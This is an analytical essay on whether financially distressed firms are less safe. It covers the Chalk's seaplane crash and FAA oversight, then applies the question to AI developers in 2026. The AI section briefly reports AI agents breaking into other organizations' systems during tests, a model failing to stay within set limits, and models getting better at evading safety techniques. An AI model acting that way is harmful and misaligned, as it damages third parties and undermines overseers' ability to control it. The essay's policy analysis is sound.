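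Mechanics had found the crack in the skin at least three times. Each time they drilled a small hole in its path, a common way to stop a crack from spreading, and twice the crack continued past the hole. Later someone riveted metal patches over the area without properly repairing the stringer underneath. Chalk's had no record of the patches. Investigators thought the company had most likely installed them itself, possibly in 2000, a year for which it could not produce the aircraft's flight logs.

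Part of a Mallard's wing structure also serves as its fuel tank, so a fuel leak can mean that the structure has cracked. Minutes of Chalk's maintenance meetings show that the aircraft that later crashed had six fuel leaks in five days in July 2005 and leaked on three consecutive days in September. Mechanics replaced the sealant. That same summer, an outside engineer traced a leak on another of the company's Mallards to a 22-inch crack, which had cut the strength of that part of the wing by about half. Chalk's rebuilt that wing but did not fully inspect its other aircraft.

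The NTSB blamed the airline for failing to find and properly repair the cracks, and the FAA for failing to notice that the airline's maintenance was deficient.

### Was money the reason?

The NTSB did not mention money in its statement of the probable cause, but some of the evidence fits a company that couldn't afford to ground its aircraft. Chalk's had three Mallards for passenger flights, and at the time of the crash one of them had no engines, so grounding another would have left it with one. A captain who resigned in January 2005 wrote to the company that when mechanics could not fix a fault quickly, they usually asked the captain to fly anyway, and that their next most common response was to sign off a repair they had not made. He was facing disciplinary action when he wrote, but other pilots also complained. One said that he and his colleagues had reported the same fuel leak 10 to 15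 times in 2004.

The maintenance supervisor, who had held the job for 26 years, told investigators that managers gave him all the parts and people he needed and never pressed him to keep aircraft flying. He had reason to defend his own work, but the company did pay for the major wing repair in the summer of 2005, and two of its first officers called the maintenance "great". Carelessness can also cause badly placed rivets and missing paperwork, even at a company with plenty of money.

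The aircraft's age is another explanation. When Grumman designed the Mallard in the 1940s, manufacturers did not have to analyze wing fatigue. The FAA later let another company fit turbine engines and raise the maximum weight without such an analysis. AVweb's *NTSB Faults FAA, Airline In Fatal Chalk's Crash* included a comment that the accident showed a gap in the safety net for older aircraft. A richer airline flying Mallards would have had the same cracks, but it might have employed its own engineers. Chalk's had none and hired outside engineers one repair at a time, so nobody with the right training was responsible for the whole fleet.

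The crash fits the argument that airlines short of money postpone repairs, but it is weak evidence for that argument. It is much better evidence about how the government handles such airlines.

### Who knew what

Two agencies have to approve a US airline. According to Groff, the DOT's Air Carrier Fitness Division decides whether a company is "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service. A new airline must prove that it has enough money for its start-up costs and a quarter of its first year's operating expenses. If the example airline were starting now, with start-up costs of $20 million and expenses of $475 million a year, it would need about $139 million. The division also looks into the managers' experience and past conduct. It monitors a new airline closely for five years and then usually reviews it informally every three or four years.

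The FAA judges safety separately from the DOT. The DOT's analysts have no inspectors, so they ask the FAA's inspectors about safety, and the inspectors rely on the analysts to check an airline's financial information.

During an informal review of Chalk's, a DOT analyst learned from the FAA that the airline had canceled flights for maintenance several times and moved the passengers to an air taxi operator. The rules forbid this because an air taxi holds a lower level of authority than a scheduled airline. Chalk's had not told the DOT about the transfers. In April 2004, the DOT wrote to Chalk's about them and about its weak finances, and sent a copy to the FAA inspector responsible for the airline's flight operations. That inspector had already told the DOT that Chalk's seemed to be run more like an air taxi than a scheduled airline, and that its managers might be too busy flying to supervise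 it properly.

In August, the DOT emailed him to ask whether he had any concerns about the airline's operations or management apart from the passenger transfers. He answered the same day, "I do not." According to Groff, the analyst then put off a decision on the airline's fitness, partly because of this answer and partly because another company might soon buy Chalk's. The DOT told the airline to report future cancellations and repeated its concerns in a letter in January 2005.

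The DOT may also have made matters slightly worse by objecting to the transfers. A careful airline cancels a flight when the aircraft needs repair, but the objection gave Chalk's more reason to keep flying an aircraft in doubtful condition. There is no evidence that Chalk's did so.

A different FAA inspector was responsible for maintenance at Chalk's and at two other airlines. He missed the July and September meetings where the company discussed the fuel leaks, but his job included reading the minutes. After the crash, he said he was comfortable with the company's maintenance. The FAA also had a report that an elevator cable had failed in flight in November 2004. The NTSB concluded that these signs, together with the DOT's letters, should have led the FAA to watch Chalk's more closely.

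Chalk's flew too little for anyone to have seen the danger in its accident record. Three aircraft each making eight flights a day would make about 8,800 departures a year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, an airline of that size should expect one accident in more than 30 years. Even at ten times that rate, it would average more than three years between accidents. The company's director of operations pointed to 86 years with an "unblemished" record, although a crash in 1994, under earlier owners, had killed two crew members.

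### The 2005 audit

Six months before the crash, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Safety Oversight of an Air Carrier Industry in Transition* (2005) examined how the FAA was responding to airlines in financial trouble. The large network airlines had lost $37.2 billion in four years. The auditors looked at five of them and five fast-growing low-cost airlines.

All five network airlines had suffered record losses and were cutting staff and closing maintenance facilities. Inspectors stepped up their checks only at the three in or near bankruptcy. They did not consider the other two financially distressed, although those two had lost $4.2 billion between 2001 and 2003. The FAA's guidance was partly responsible. It listed warning signs, such as faults that kept recurring after repair, which Chalk's had. But it contained no instruction to change inspection plans until an airline declared bankruptcy.

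The financial information in the inspectors' database was also wrong. It failed to show one network airline's bankruptcy for six of the seven months it lasted, and it showed a low-cost airline as bankrupt nine months before it filed. These errors probably did less harm than they might seem to, because a big airline's bankruptcy is front-page news. Similar errors about a small company like Chalk's would have mattered more, because few newspapers would cover its troubles.

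In the 2003 fiscal year, inspectors at the five network airlines did not complete 938 (26 percent) of their 3,541 planned inspections. More than half of the missed inspections were in areas where they had already identified risks. The true shortfall was smaller, because inspectors at the three most troubled airlines were making many unplanned checks. But inspectors at half of the ten airlines told the auditors that they were reluctant to record a risk, because the system would then require more inspections than they could finish in a year. An airline might therefore have had few recorded risks because its inspector was overworked.

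The audit also describes how financial trouble could affect safety in a way that has little to do with maintenance budgets. After a series of incidents at one network airline, FAA inspectors decided that stress and fatigue might have contributed among pilots who had taken large pay cuts and were flying extra hours to make up the lost income. A study that measured only the airline's spending on safety would miss this effect.

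Small airlines got far less attention than large ones. The FAA assigned about 582 inspectors to the 15 airlines under its newer, risk-based system, which it had introduced after the ValuJet crash of 1996, and 495 to the other 112, which included Chalk's. The first group had about 39 inspectors per airline and the second had four or five. Much of the gap reflects size, since a big airline has more aircraft to inspect. But GAO reported that the 99 passenger airlines outside the newer system in September 2005 had carried about 200 million passengers the year before.

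The FAA disputed some of the auditors' conclusions but agreed, at least in part, to act on all their original recommendations. One was to give inspectors clearer instructions on airlines in financial distress.

### The 2006 scoring sheet

The idea that inspectors should watch for financial distress was not new. The NTSB had recommended it in 1988, after an AvAir aircraft crashed in North Carolina, and the FAA had issued guidance in response. In March 2006, three months after the Chalk's crash, the FAA added scoring sheets to this guidance. One of them, which Groff reproduces, covers financial stability. An inspector looks for three signs:

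- The airline is putting off spending that it can postpone, such as new equipment, training or advertising.
- It is selling assets, such as spare parts, or selling aircraft and leasing them back.
- It has lost valuable suppliers.

The inspector then gives a score, with a low number meaning high risk.

| What the inspector finds | Score |
|---|---|
| All three signs | 1–2 |
| Two signs | 3–5 |
| One sign | 6–7 |
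| No signs | 8–9 |
| The airline is financially stable | 10 |

Suppose the example airline, which loses $15 million a year after interest, postpones buying a flight simulator. That is one sign, so it scores 6 or 7. If it then sells five aircraft and leases them back to raise cash, its score drops to between 3 and 5. If the company that overhauls its engines then stops working for it because of unpaid bills, its score drops to 1 or 2.

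The inspector has to use judgement at every step. Many healthy airlines sell aircraft and lease them back, and postponing an advertising campaign counts the same as postponing pilot training. Within a range, the choice between a 3 and a 5 depends only on the inspector's opinion.

The inspector adds this financial score to the airline's scores for safety and workforce, and if the total is low enough, the FAA must begin a formal review of the risks. Because the scores are added, a good result on one sheet can hide a bad one on another. If there were only three sheets, an airline scoring 2 for finances and 8 on each of the others would have the same total, 18, as an airline scoring 6 on all three, even though the first might be weeks from running out of money.

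Chalk's might not have scored badly on the financial sheet. According to the NTSB, the DOT was concerned about the airline's weak financial position and the passenger transfers, but not about asset sales or lost suppliers. With at most one of the sheet's warning signs, Chalk's would have scored 6 or better. The safety and workforce sheets would have been more likely to flag the airline, because its aircraft had recurring faults and several captains had left.

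### Why the FAA gave up its list

The FAA once tried to keep a list of "distressed carriers" but found it could not defend the ratings. Groff adds that the effect of financial trouble on safety varies greatly with an airline's circumstances and how it responds.

Such a list would be hard to defend even if Rose's estimate for small airlines is right. By that estimate, an airline with 50,000 departures a year has about a 16 percent chance of at least one accident in a given year when its margin is 5 percent, and a 20 percent chance when its margin is minus 5 percent. About 80 percent of the airlines on the list would therefore have no accident that year, compared with about 84 percent of those left off it. An airline that objected to its rating could point to a clean record, and the FAA would have no record of its own to counter it.

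Being on the list could also hurt the airline if the list became public. Passengers and lenders might leave, worsening its finances, much as a credit downgrade raises an airline's borrowing costs. A regulator can ask for an extra inspection on a suspicion, but it needs better evidence to label a company publicly.

### Averages and single airlines

In January 2008, Groff concluded that researchers had not found any financial measure that reliably warns of future safety problems. The studies he reviewed conflicted, and he thought the measures were unsuitable. Profits can rise whether an airline is getting safer or more dangerous, and most airlines have no bond rating. Credit scores, which the FAA's inspectors could look up in their database, fall after an airline has already run into trouble, and many airlines have such low scores in ordinary years that they have little room to fall further.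 He found the link between finances and safety "intuitively plausible" but thought that judging the risk at a particular airline would still depend largely on the inspector's skill and diligence.

Rose's suggestion that the FAA use her findings to decide where to send inspectors need not conflict with Groff's conclusion, because a measure that is useless for predicting which airline will crash can still be useful for dividing up inspectors' time. Suppose the FAA can carry out extra inspections at 15 small airlines for five years, and that the inspections prevent one accident in ten. The FAA should expect to prevent about 1.3 accidents if it picks airlines with a margin of 5 percent, and about 1.7 if it picks airlines with a margin of minus 5 percent. The difference is small, but achieving it requires no additional inspections.

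The gain matters because inspectors are scarce. In later testimony, the DOT Office of Inspector General said that the FAA would never have enough inspectors to monitor every aspect of the industry continuously. But Rose's estimate is uncertain, and at the low end of its range the gain would be almost zero.

Direct evidence of a safety problem is a better guide for an inspector than an airline's finances. Even at the top of Rose's range, a 10-point fall in a small airline's margin raises its accident rate by 59 percent, while the leaks on the Chalk's aircraft came from close to where the wing failed. Inspectors could sensibly have treated the DOT's letters as a reason to read the maintenance minutes carefully. This is roughly the NTSB's position, that financial distress can be a sign that an airline needs more surveillance.

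### How inspection can hide the link

If the FAA followed Rose's advice and it worked, later researchers would find a weaker link between finances and accidents than the one that prompted the advice.

Suppose that financial distress would raise an airline's accident rate by a proportion d if inspectors did nothing, and that extra inspections at distressed airlines prevent a proportion s of their accidents. The accident rate at a distressed airline, compared with a healthy one, is then

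(1 + d) × (1 − s)

Rose's estimate of d for a small airline whose margin falls by 10 points is 0.32. At that value, if the inspections prevent 10 percent of accidents, the gap shrinks from 32 percent to 19 percent, and if they prevent 24 percent, it disappears. If they prevent 35 percent, the distressed airline looks about 14 percent safer than the healthy one. This could explain Madsen's finding that airlines far below their profit targets had fewer accidents, if inspectors were already giving those airlines more attention.

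If extra inspections closed the 32 percent gap, a researcher would correctly report no link between finances and accidents. But a regulator who concluded that finances don't matter and stopped the extra inspections would bring the gap back. Rose's estimates come from years when inspectors were at work, so they may also understate how much financial distress would raise accident rates without inspections.

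The argument can explain away any study that finds no link, so it needs separate evidence that inspectors concentrate on distressed airlines and that their visits prevent accidents. The DOT Office of Inspector General provides some evidence of the first, since inspectors increased their checks at the three airlines in or near bankruptcy. They did not do so at the two that were losing billions but were not near bankruptcy, and they did nothing at Chalk's. On this evidence, inspection probably hides part of the link at large bankrupt airlines and little of it elsewhere.

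The auditors noted that no large passenger airline had had a fatal crash for more than three years, despite the losses. They suggested that newer aircraft and better systems for analyzing flight data might have helped. This record is weak evidence that the extra inspections prevent accidents, because a few years without a fatal crash would not be surprising whether or not they worked.

A direct test would compare distressed airlines that received extra inspections with distressed airlines that did not. If the inspections prevent 24 percent of accidents, the group without extra inspections would need about 240 expected accidents for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the same calculation as for the early studies. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, an airline with 500,000 departures a year would take about 140 years to have that many.

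## What the airline evidence suggests about AI developers short of money

The airline argument is easy to extend to companies that develop advanced AI. These companies pay for tests before each release, for security, and for staff who study how their models might cause harm. Customers see almost none of this work. If a developer ran short of money, its managers might cut this work first, much as a struggling airline might shorten its pilot training.

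No published study appears to have compared AI developers' finances with their safety practice or with the harm their models cause. The airline research can suggest what to look for, but how far it applies depends on whether AI developers are in a similar position to airlines.

### Do the conditions hold?

The argument depends on safety being hard to observe, and it is probably harder to observe in AI than in aviation. An airline that postpones an inspection at least knows it has done so, and a mechanic who looks in the right place can find a crack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026, before its initial public offering. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wrote there that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they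 behave as intended "may decline as a result". A developer could therefore spend too little on safety without knowing it.

Outsiders do get some information. SaferAI, an organization that grades AI developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, points out that Anthropic's valuation rose by more than $900 billion while the low grade was public. Investors may have thought the grade was wrong or unimportant, but it clearly didn't deter them.

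Limited liability matters less at a rich developer than at a poor one. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.4 trillion in early December 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). If an incident cost its victims $10 billion and courts made Anthropic pay, its shareholders would bear the whole loss, while the owners of a developer worth $500 million would bear only a twentieth. But if the harm ran to tens of trillions, Anthropic's owners would also bear only a fraction of the loss. Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

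Airlines insure against most of the direct costs of a crash, but AI developers may not be able to. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), US state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

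An uninsured developer rich enough to pay for its own accidents has more reason to prevent them than an insured airline has, but no insurer checks its work or charges it more for carelessness. LawAI, a legal research group, has published an argument that insurance improves safety mainly when the insured would otherwise have too little reason to take care. A small developer with little to lose is in that position. It would benefit most from an insurer's scrutiny but may find insurance hardest to get.

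The shareholders' gamble also requires that shareholders, or managers acting for them, make the decisions. Anthropic has an unusual arrangement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company elects most of its directors. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders will have no say, but this also means they cannot push managers into a gamble. The protection still depends on the people who do have a say. The founders control just over half the votes on most matters other than electing directors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

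Government inspection of AI developers is much weaker than inspection of airlines. The FAA could ground an airline and assigned inspectors to each one, though it had too few of them. Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control* describes an executive order that gives the US government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful models before release. Inspection may have hidden part of the link between finances and accidents at large airlines. Because AI developers face so little inspection, any effect of a money shortage should be easier to see if someone were counting incidents.

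Outsiders would bear much of the harm from an unsafe AI developer. A crash kills an airline's own customers and crew, so both have a reason to avoid a dangerous airline. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other companies' computers. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The companies they broke into could not have protected themselves by refusing to buy from OpenAI. Passengers rarely left airlines after crashes, and customers have even less reason to leave an AI developer when the victim is someone else.

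### Planned losses and real distress

The remaining condition is a shortage of cash. An airline that spends more than it earns is usually in financial trouble, but an AI developer may be losing money because investors have paid it to grow. The table compares the two largest companies whose main business is developing AI models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $0.4 billion |
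| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | about $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | about −135 percent | about −3 percent |
| Cash and short-term investments | over $100 billion (September) | $131.7 billion (June) |

Anthropic's figures come from its filings, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. OpenAI's figures are less certain because it is still a private company and most come from press reports, including TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) for the earlier revenue and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026) for its cash.

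Net losses are a particularly bad measure of distress here. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 included a $72.4 billion accounting charge. The charge arose because the company's growth in value increased the value of what it owed to investors holding notes that could turn into shares. The net profit margin, which Khadivar and colleagues used for airlines, would therefore make Anthropic look more distressed as investors valued it more highly. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the same six months at plus $3.9 billion.

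People familiar with OpenAI's accounts said it would use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It used up $8 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026), and expects to use up $40 billion in 2027.

If OpenAI had $100 billion at the end of September and spent $15 billion more than it took in over the rest of 2026, it would have about $45 billion left at the end of 2027 without raising anything. Dina reports that in July OpenAI forecast a total outflow of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Subtracting $85 billion for 2026 and 2027 leaves about $64 billion a year, so the money would run out during 2028. The calculation mixes forecasts made at different times, but it shows that OpenAI can pay its bills for now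 and will need investors' continued confidence to keep doing so.

That confidence has weakened a little. OpenAI cut the target for its latest sale of shares to private investors from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $15 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Dina adds that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. So Noronha and Singal's measure of financial health, the bond rating, can't be used for the developer whose finances people worry about most.

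Anthropic's risk is less visible. By the end of September 2026, it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, while its revenue at the third-quarter rate was about $68 billion a year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that many of its costs are fixed while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so slow growth could leave it short of cash. Like the example airline's interest payments, these commitments matter little while business is good but could matter a great deal if business worsened. Anthropic has plenty of protection for now, since its IPO in November raised more than $100 billion.

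Neither company was in financial distress in December 2026, but smaller developers have been. Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, ran short of money in 2024. Its founder resigned as chief executive in March, it laid off about a tenth of its staff in April, and new investors took over its funding in June. There seems to be no public account of what happened to its safety work in those months, so we can learn almost nothing about how financial distress affects safety from the clearest case of a developer short of money. This lack of information may be typical, because a struggling small company attracts less scrutiny than OpenAI and has fewer staff left to describe what it cut.

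### Weaker pledges and reorganized safety teams

The best evidence for the inference is Anthropic's change to its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the new version replaced that commitment with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals that the company calls ambitious but nonbinding. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

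Anthropic was not short of money at the time. It raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion. The change fits McKenzie's argument about airlines after 1978 much better, because in that argument the pressure comes from rivals with lower standards and can affect a rich company as easily as a poor one. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus similarly, to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

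The changes to safety staff at OpenAI are harder to interpret. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this, said the work continued under its new head of safety, and described the change as streamlining before an IPO. The same account says nobody appears to have lost a job.

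In early October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, two of whom had helped investigate the summer's most serious break-in. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. The three called this a pretext and said the company was punishing them for speaking out or working with outside researchers. They also warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues. If they are right, OpenAI has weakened one of the few checks on its safety, since its staff know far more about it than customers do. But neither side says the company was trying to save money.

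No safety cut at a major developer is therefore clearly tied to cost. A company could hide a cost motive, perhaps by describing cuts before a share sale as "streamlining". But dismissing three people or moving a team would save OpenAI very little compared with $45 billion.

### Pauses and incidents at well-funded companies

OpenAI repeatedly delayed work for safety reasons in August and September 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In late September it stopped training its most capable models again. It then shelved a release planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its set limits during tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic,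 according to its prospectus, also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

OpenAI did this with an operating margin far below that of any airline in Rose's study, so heavy planned losses evidently do not prevent a company from paying for safety. The pauses are weaker evidence about what happens when a company runs out of cash. OpenAI spends about $45 billion a year more than it takes in, or about $870 million a week. If two weeks of that spending had earned nothing, it would have lost about $1.7 billion, less than 2 percent of its reserves. A developer with similar costs and $2 billion in the bank could not have afforded the same pause.

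OpenAI also acted after a break-in that had become public, much as the financially weak airlines in Gaba and Greve's study acted after crashes. A company can respond firmly to a public failure and still neglect work that outsiders wouldn't notice. Evidence of any such neglect would have to come from before July 2026, and there is little public information about those months.

The best-documented incidents of the year came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-funded developers in the world. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). This counts against the idea that a shortage of money is a main cause of such incidents. But it doesn't show that rich developers are more dangerous per test or per customer.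 They have the most capable models and run the most tests, much as American Airlines had more accidents than a small Alaskan carrier because it flew more.

Disclosure is a problem too. Outside researchers learned a lot about the summer's events because OpenAI let two research groups examine its internal records. A small developer with similar problems might not have noticed them, or might have noticed them and told no one.

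### Which airline result might carry over?

At most, the direction of an airline result might apply to AI developers, but none of the numbers do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating margins in the third quarter of 2026 differed by about 132 percentage points, or 17 times the standard deviation in Rose's data. Her estimate for all airlines would imply that OpenAI should have 3.6 times as many accidents as Anthropic, and her largest estimate for small airlines would imply 39 times as many. Neither figure is meaningful, because no airline in her data could have lost money on that scale and kept flying.

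If the stronger link at small airlines carried over to AI, regulators should worry most about small developers. Some of Rose's explanations, such as small reserves and difficulty borrowing, apply to them. But new laws tend to exempt them. Illinois's 2026 law on advanced AI has a revenue threshold of $500 million. In 2024 Anthropic had revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of nearly $3 billion. The same threshold would have exempted it in one of the years when it depended most on investors.

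There is still a reasonable case for such revenue thresholds. If a small developer's models are less capable, its worst accident will probably be less serious, and compliance costs fall most heavily on companies with little revenue. Among airlines, financial distress could cause more accidents at a large carrier than at a small one, even if it raised the small carrier's accident rate more. But revenue is a poor measure of how much harm a developer could do. A developer that lets anyone download its models for free may earn very little from a system that millions of people use.

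If Madsen's result applied to AI developers, the danger would be greatest when a company was close to a financial target and a small saving or an early release could decide whether it met it. This fits the largest developers' situation better than the size pattern does. In early December, OpenAI was about $5 billion short of the $20 billion it wanted to raise, and it had put off its IPO until 2027. Anthropic has just become a listed company, so analysts will forecast its profits every quarter, giving it the kind of target that Caskey and Ozel studied.

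Events before these companies' share sales give this idea mixed support. The reported changes to OpenAI's Preparedness team fit it, if the company made them with an IPO in mind. But OpenAI also shelved a model while it was seeking new investors, and Anthropic disclosed the delay to its own model in its prospectus. A share sale also forces a company to describe its risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of them. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list is weak evidence of care, but it gives outsiders something to check later.

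It is also possible that no airline result carries over, because AI developers are short of computing power and time rather than money. Safety tests need computing power that a developer could otherwise use to train its next model or serve customers. Anthropic told investors that it competes with richer companies for computing power, and that if it failed to allocate that power well, it might fall behind or be unable to serve its customers adequately. A company with $130 billion in the bank can still be short of chips. Ortutay also reports Anthropic's warning that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. In that case a developer could become less safe as it became richer, because faster growth would leave less time to test each model.

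Competition and deadlines currently look like a bigger threat to safety at the largest AI developers than a shortage of money. The airline argument that financial distress makes firms less safe is more plausible for small developers, but there is hardly any evidence to test it.

### What a study would need

To repeat Rose's study for AI, a researcher would first need a count of incidents. Aviation has an agreed definition of an accident and an agency that investigates, but no one keeps a comparable official count for AI, and what counts as one incident is unclear. If hundreds of agents break into a company's computers together, that could count as one event or as hundreds. Poisson regression assumes that events are independent, so counting each agent separately would make the results look much more certain than they are.

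The study would also need an equivalent of departures. Suppose one developer's agents work for 100 million hours in a year and cause two incidents, while another's work for 10 million hours and cause one. The first developer has more incidents, but the second has five times as many per hour. Hours of customer use would be the wrong measure for the incidents of summer 2026, which happened during the developers' own tests. Hours of testing would make a company look safer if it ran more easy tests. Counting incidents per model released would be simpler, but there are few releases and they differ enormously.

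Even with good counts, there are too few companies. Suppose developers short of money had twice as many incidents as the others, a much larger effect than Rose found. By the same method as for the early airline studies, with N expected incidents in the poorer group and N/2 in the richer one,

N/2 = 2.8 × √(1.5N)

N = 4 × 2.8² × 1.5 ≈ 47

The study would need about 70 serious incidents. Six developers followed for five years provide 30 company-years, so each developer would have to average more than two serious incidents a year. Detecting a 10 percent difference would take about 2,800 incidents, the same number as in aviation.

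Comparing each developer with itself over time would not solve this. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operating margin improved from −184 percent to −4 percent, its revenue grew 14-fold, and its models became more capable. If its incidents increased, the comparison could not show which change was responsible. Rose's year terms controlled for changes across the whole industry, but they need data on many companies in each year.

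A more practical comparison might be between OpenAI and companies such as Google and Meta, which pay for AI development out of large advertising profits. If a shortage of money makes developers careless, OpenAI should neglect testing more than these companies do, at least when it is having trouble raising funds. The comparison would be crude, since Google and Meta also face competition and deadlines. But researchers wouldn't have to wait for accidents, because they could examine how long each company tests a model before release.

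### A fitness check or published safety spending

Regulators could borrow the DOT's financial test for new airlines, which centers on a quarter's operating expenses. Judging by its revenue and operating loss, OpenAI spent about $23.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its reserves would have covered more than four such quarters with no revenue. Anthropic spent about $17.5 billion, and its June reserves would have covered seven. A rule copied from aviation would therefore have flagged neither company before the incidents of 2026.

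The rule would mainly affect small developers. That could be useful if they are the ones who cut corners when money runs out, but it would also keep out new competitors and favor companies that are already rich. A public finding that a developer was unfit could frighten off its investors and cause the failure that the regulator feared. A warning is also useful only if someone can act on it. The DOT could at least write to FAA inspectors about Chalk's, though they did little, while an AI regulator with no inspectors would have nobody to investigate the developer.

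A financial check would be more useful for preparing for a developer's closure. When Spirit Airlines shut down, it sold its internal records to raise money. A failed AI developer's most valuable asset may be its models, and its creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, who might have no safety staff. A regulator could require each developer to explain in advance who would look after its models and monitor their use if it ran out of money. Such a plan would cost little, and it would be worthwhile even if poor developers were as careful as rich ones.

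Regulators could also make developers publish what they spend on safety. The figures would help show whether companies short of money spend less on safety, which most of the airline research did not test. If a developer cut its safety spending by a third during a difficult funding round, the cut would show in its accounts within a year, while the incidents it caused might take much longer to appear or never become public.

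Figures on developers' safety spending would be easy to misread. Suppose a developer spends $500 million of its $20 billion budget on safety one year and $600 million of $40 billion the next. Its safety spending has risen by a fifth, but its share of the total has fallen from 2.5 to 1.5 percent. Whether that is a cut depends on whether a more expensive model costs more to test, which nobody outside the company knows. Developers would also have to decide what counts as safety spending. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and the product, so a company that wanted to look careful could label a lot of ordinary development as safety.

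Accidents may also lead companies to spend more on safety, which made airlines' maintenance budgets hard to interpret. OpenAI's safety spending may well have risen after the summer of 2026 for this reason. If so, ranking developers by safety spending would place one higher because it had just had an incident. Regulators would learn more by following one developer over time and asking for details that are harder to relabel, such as how many days it tested each model before release and how much computing power it reserved for the tests.
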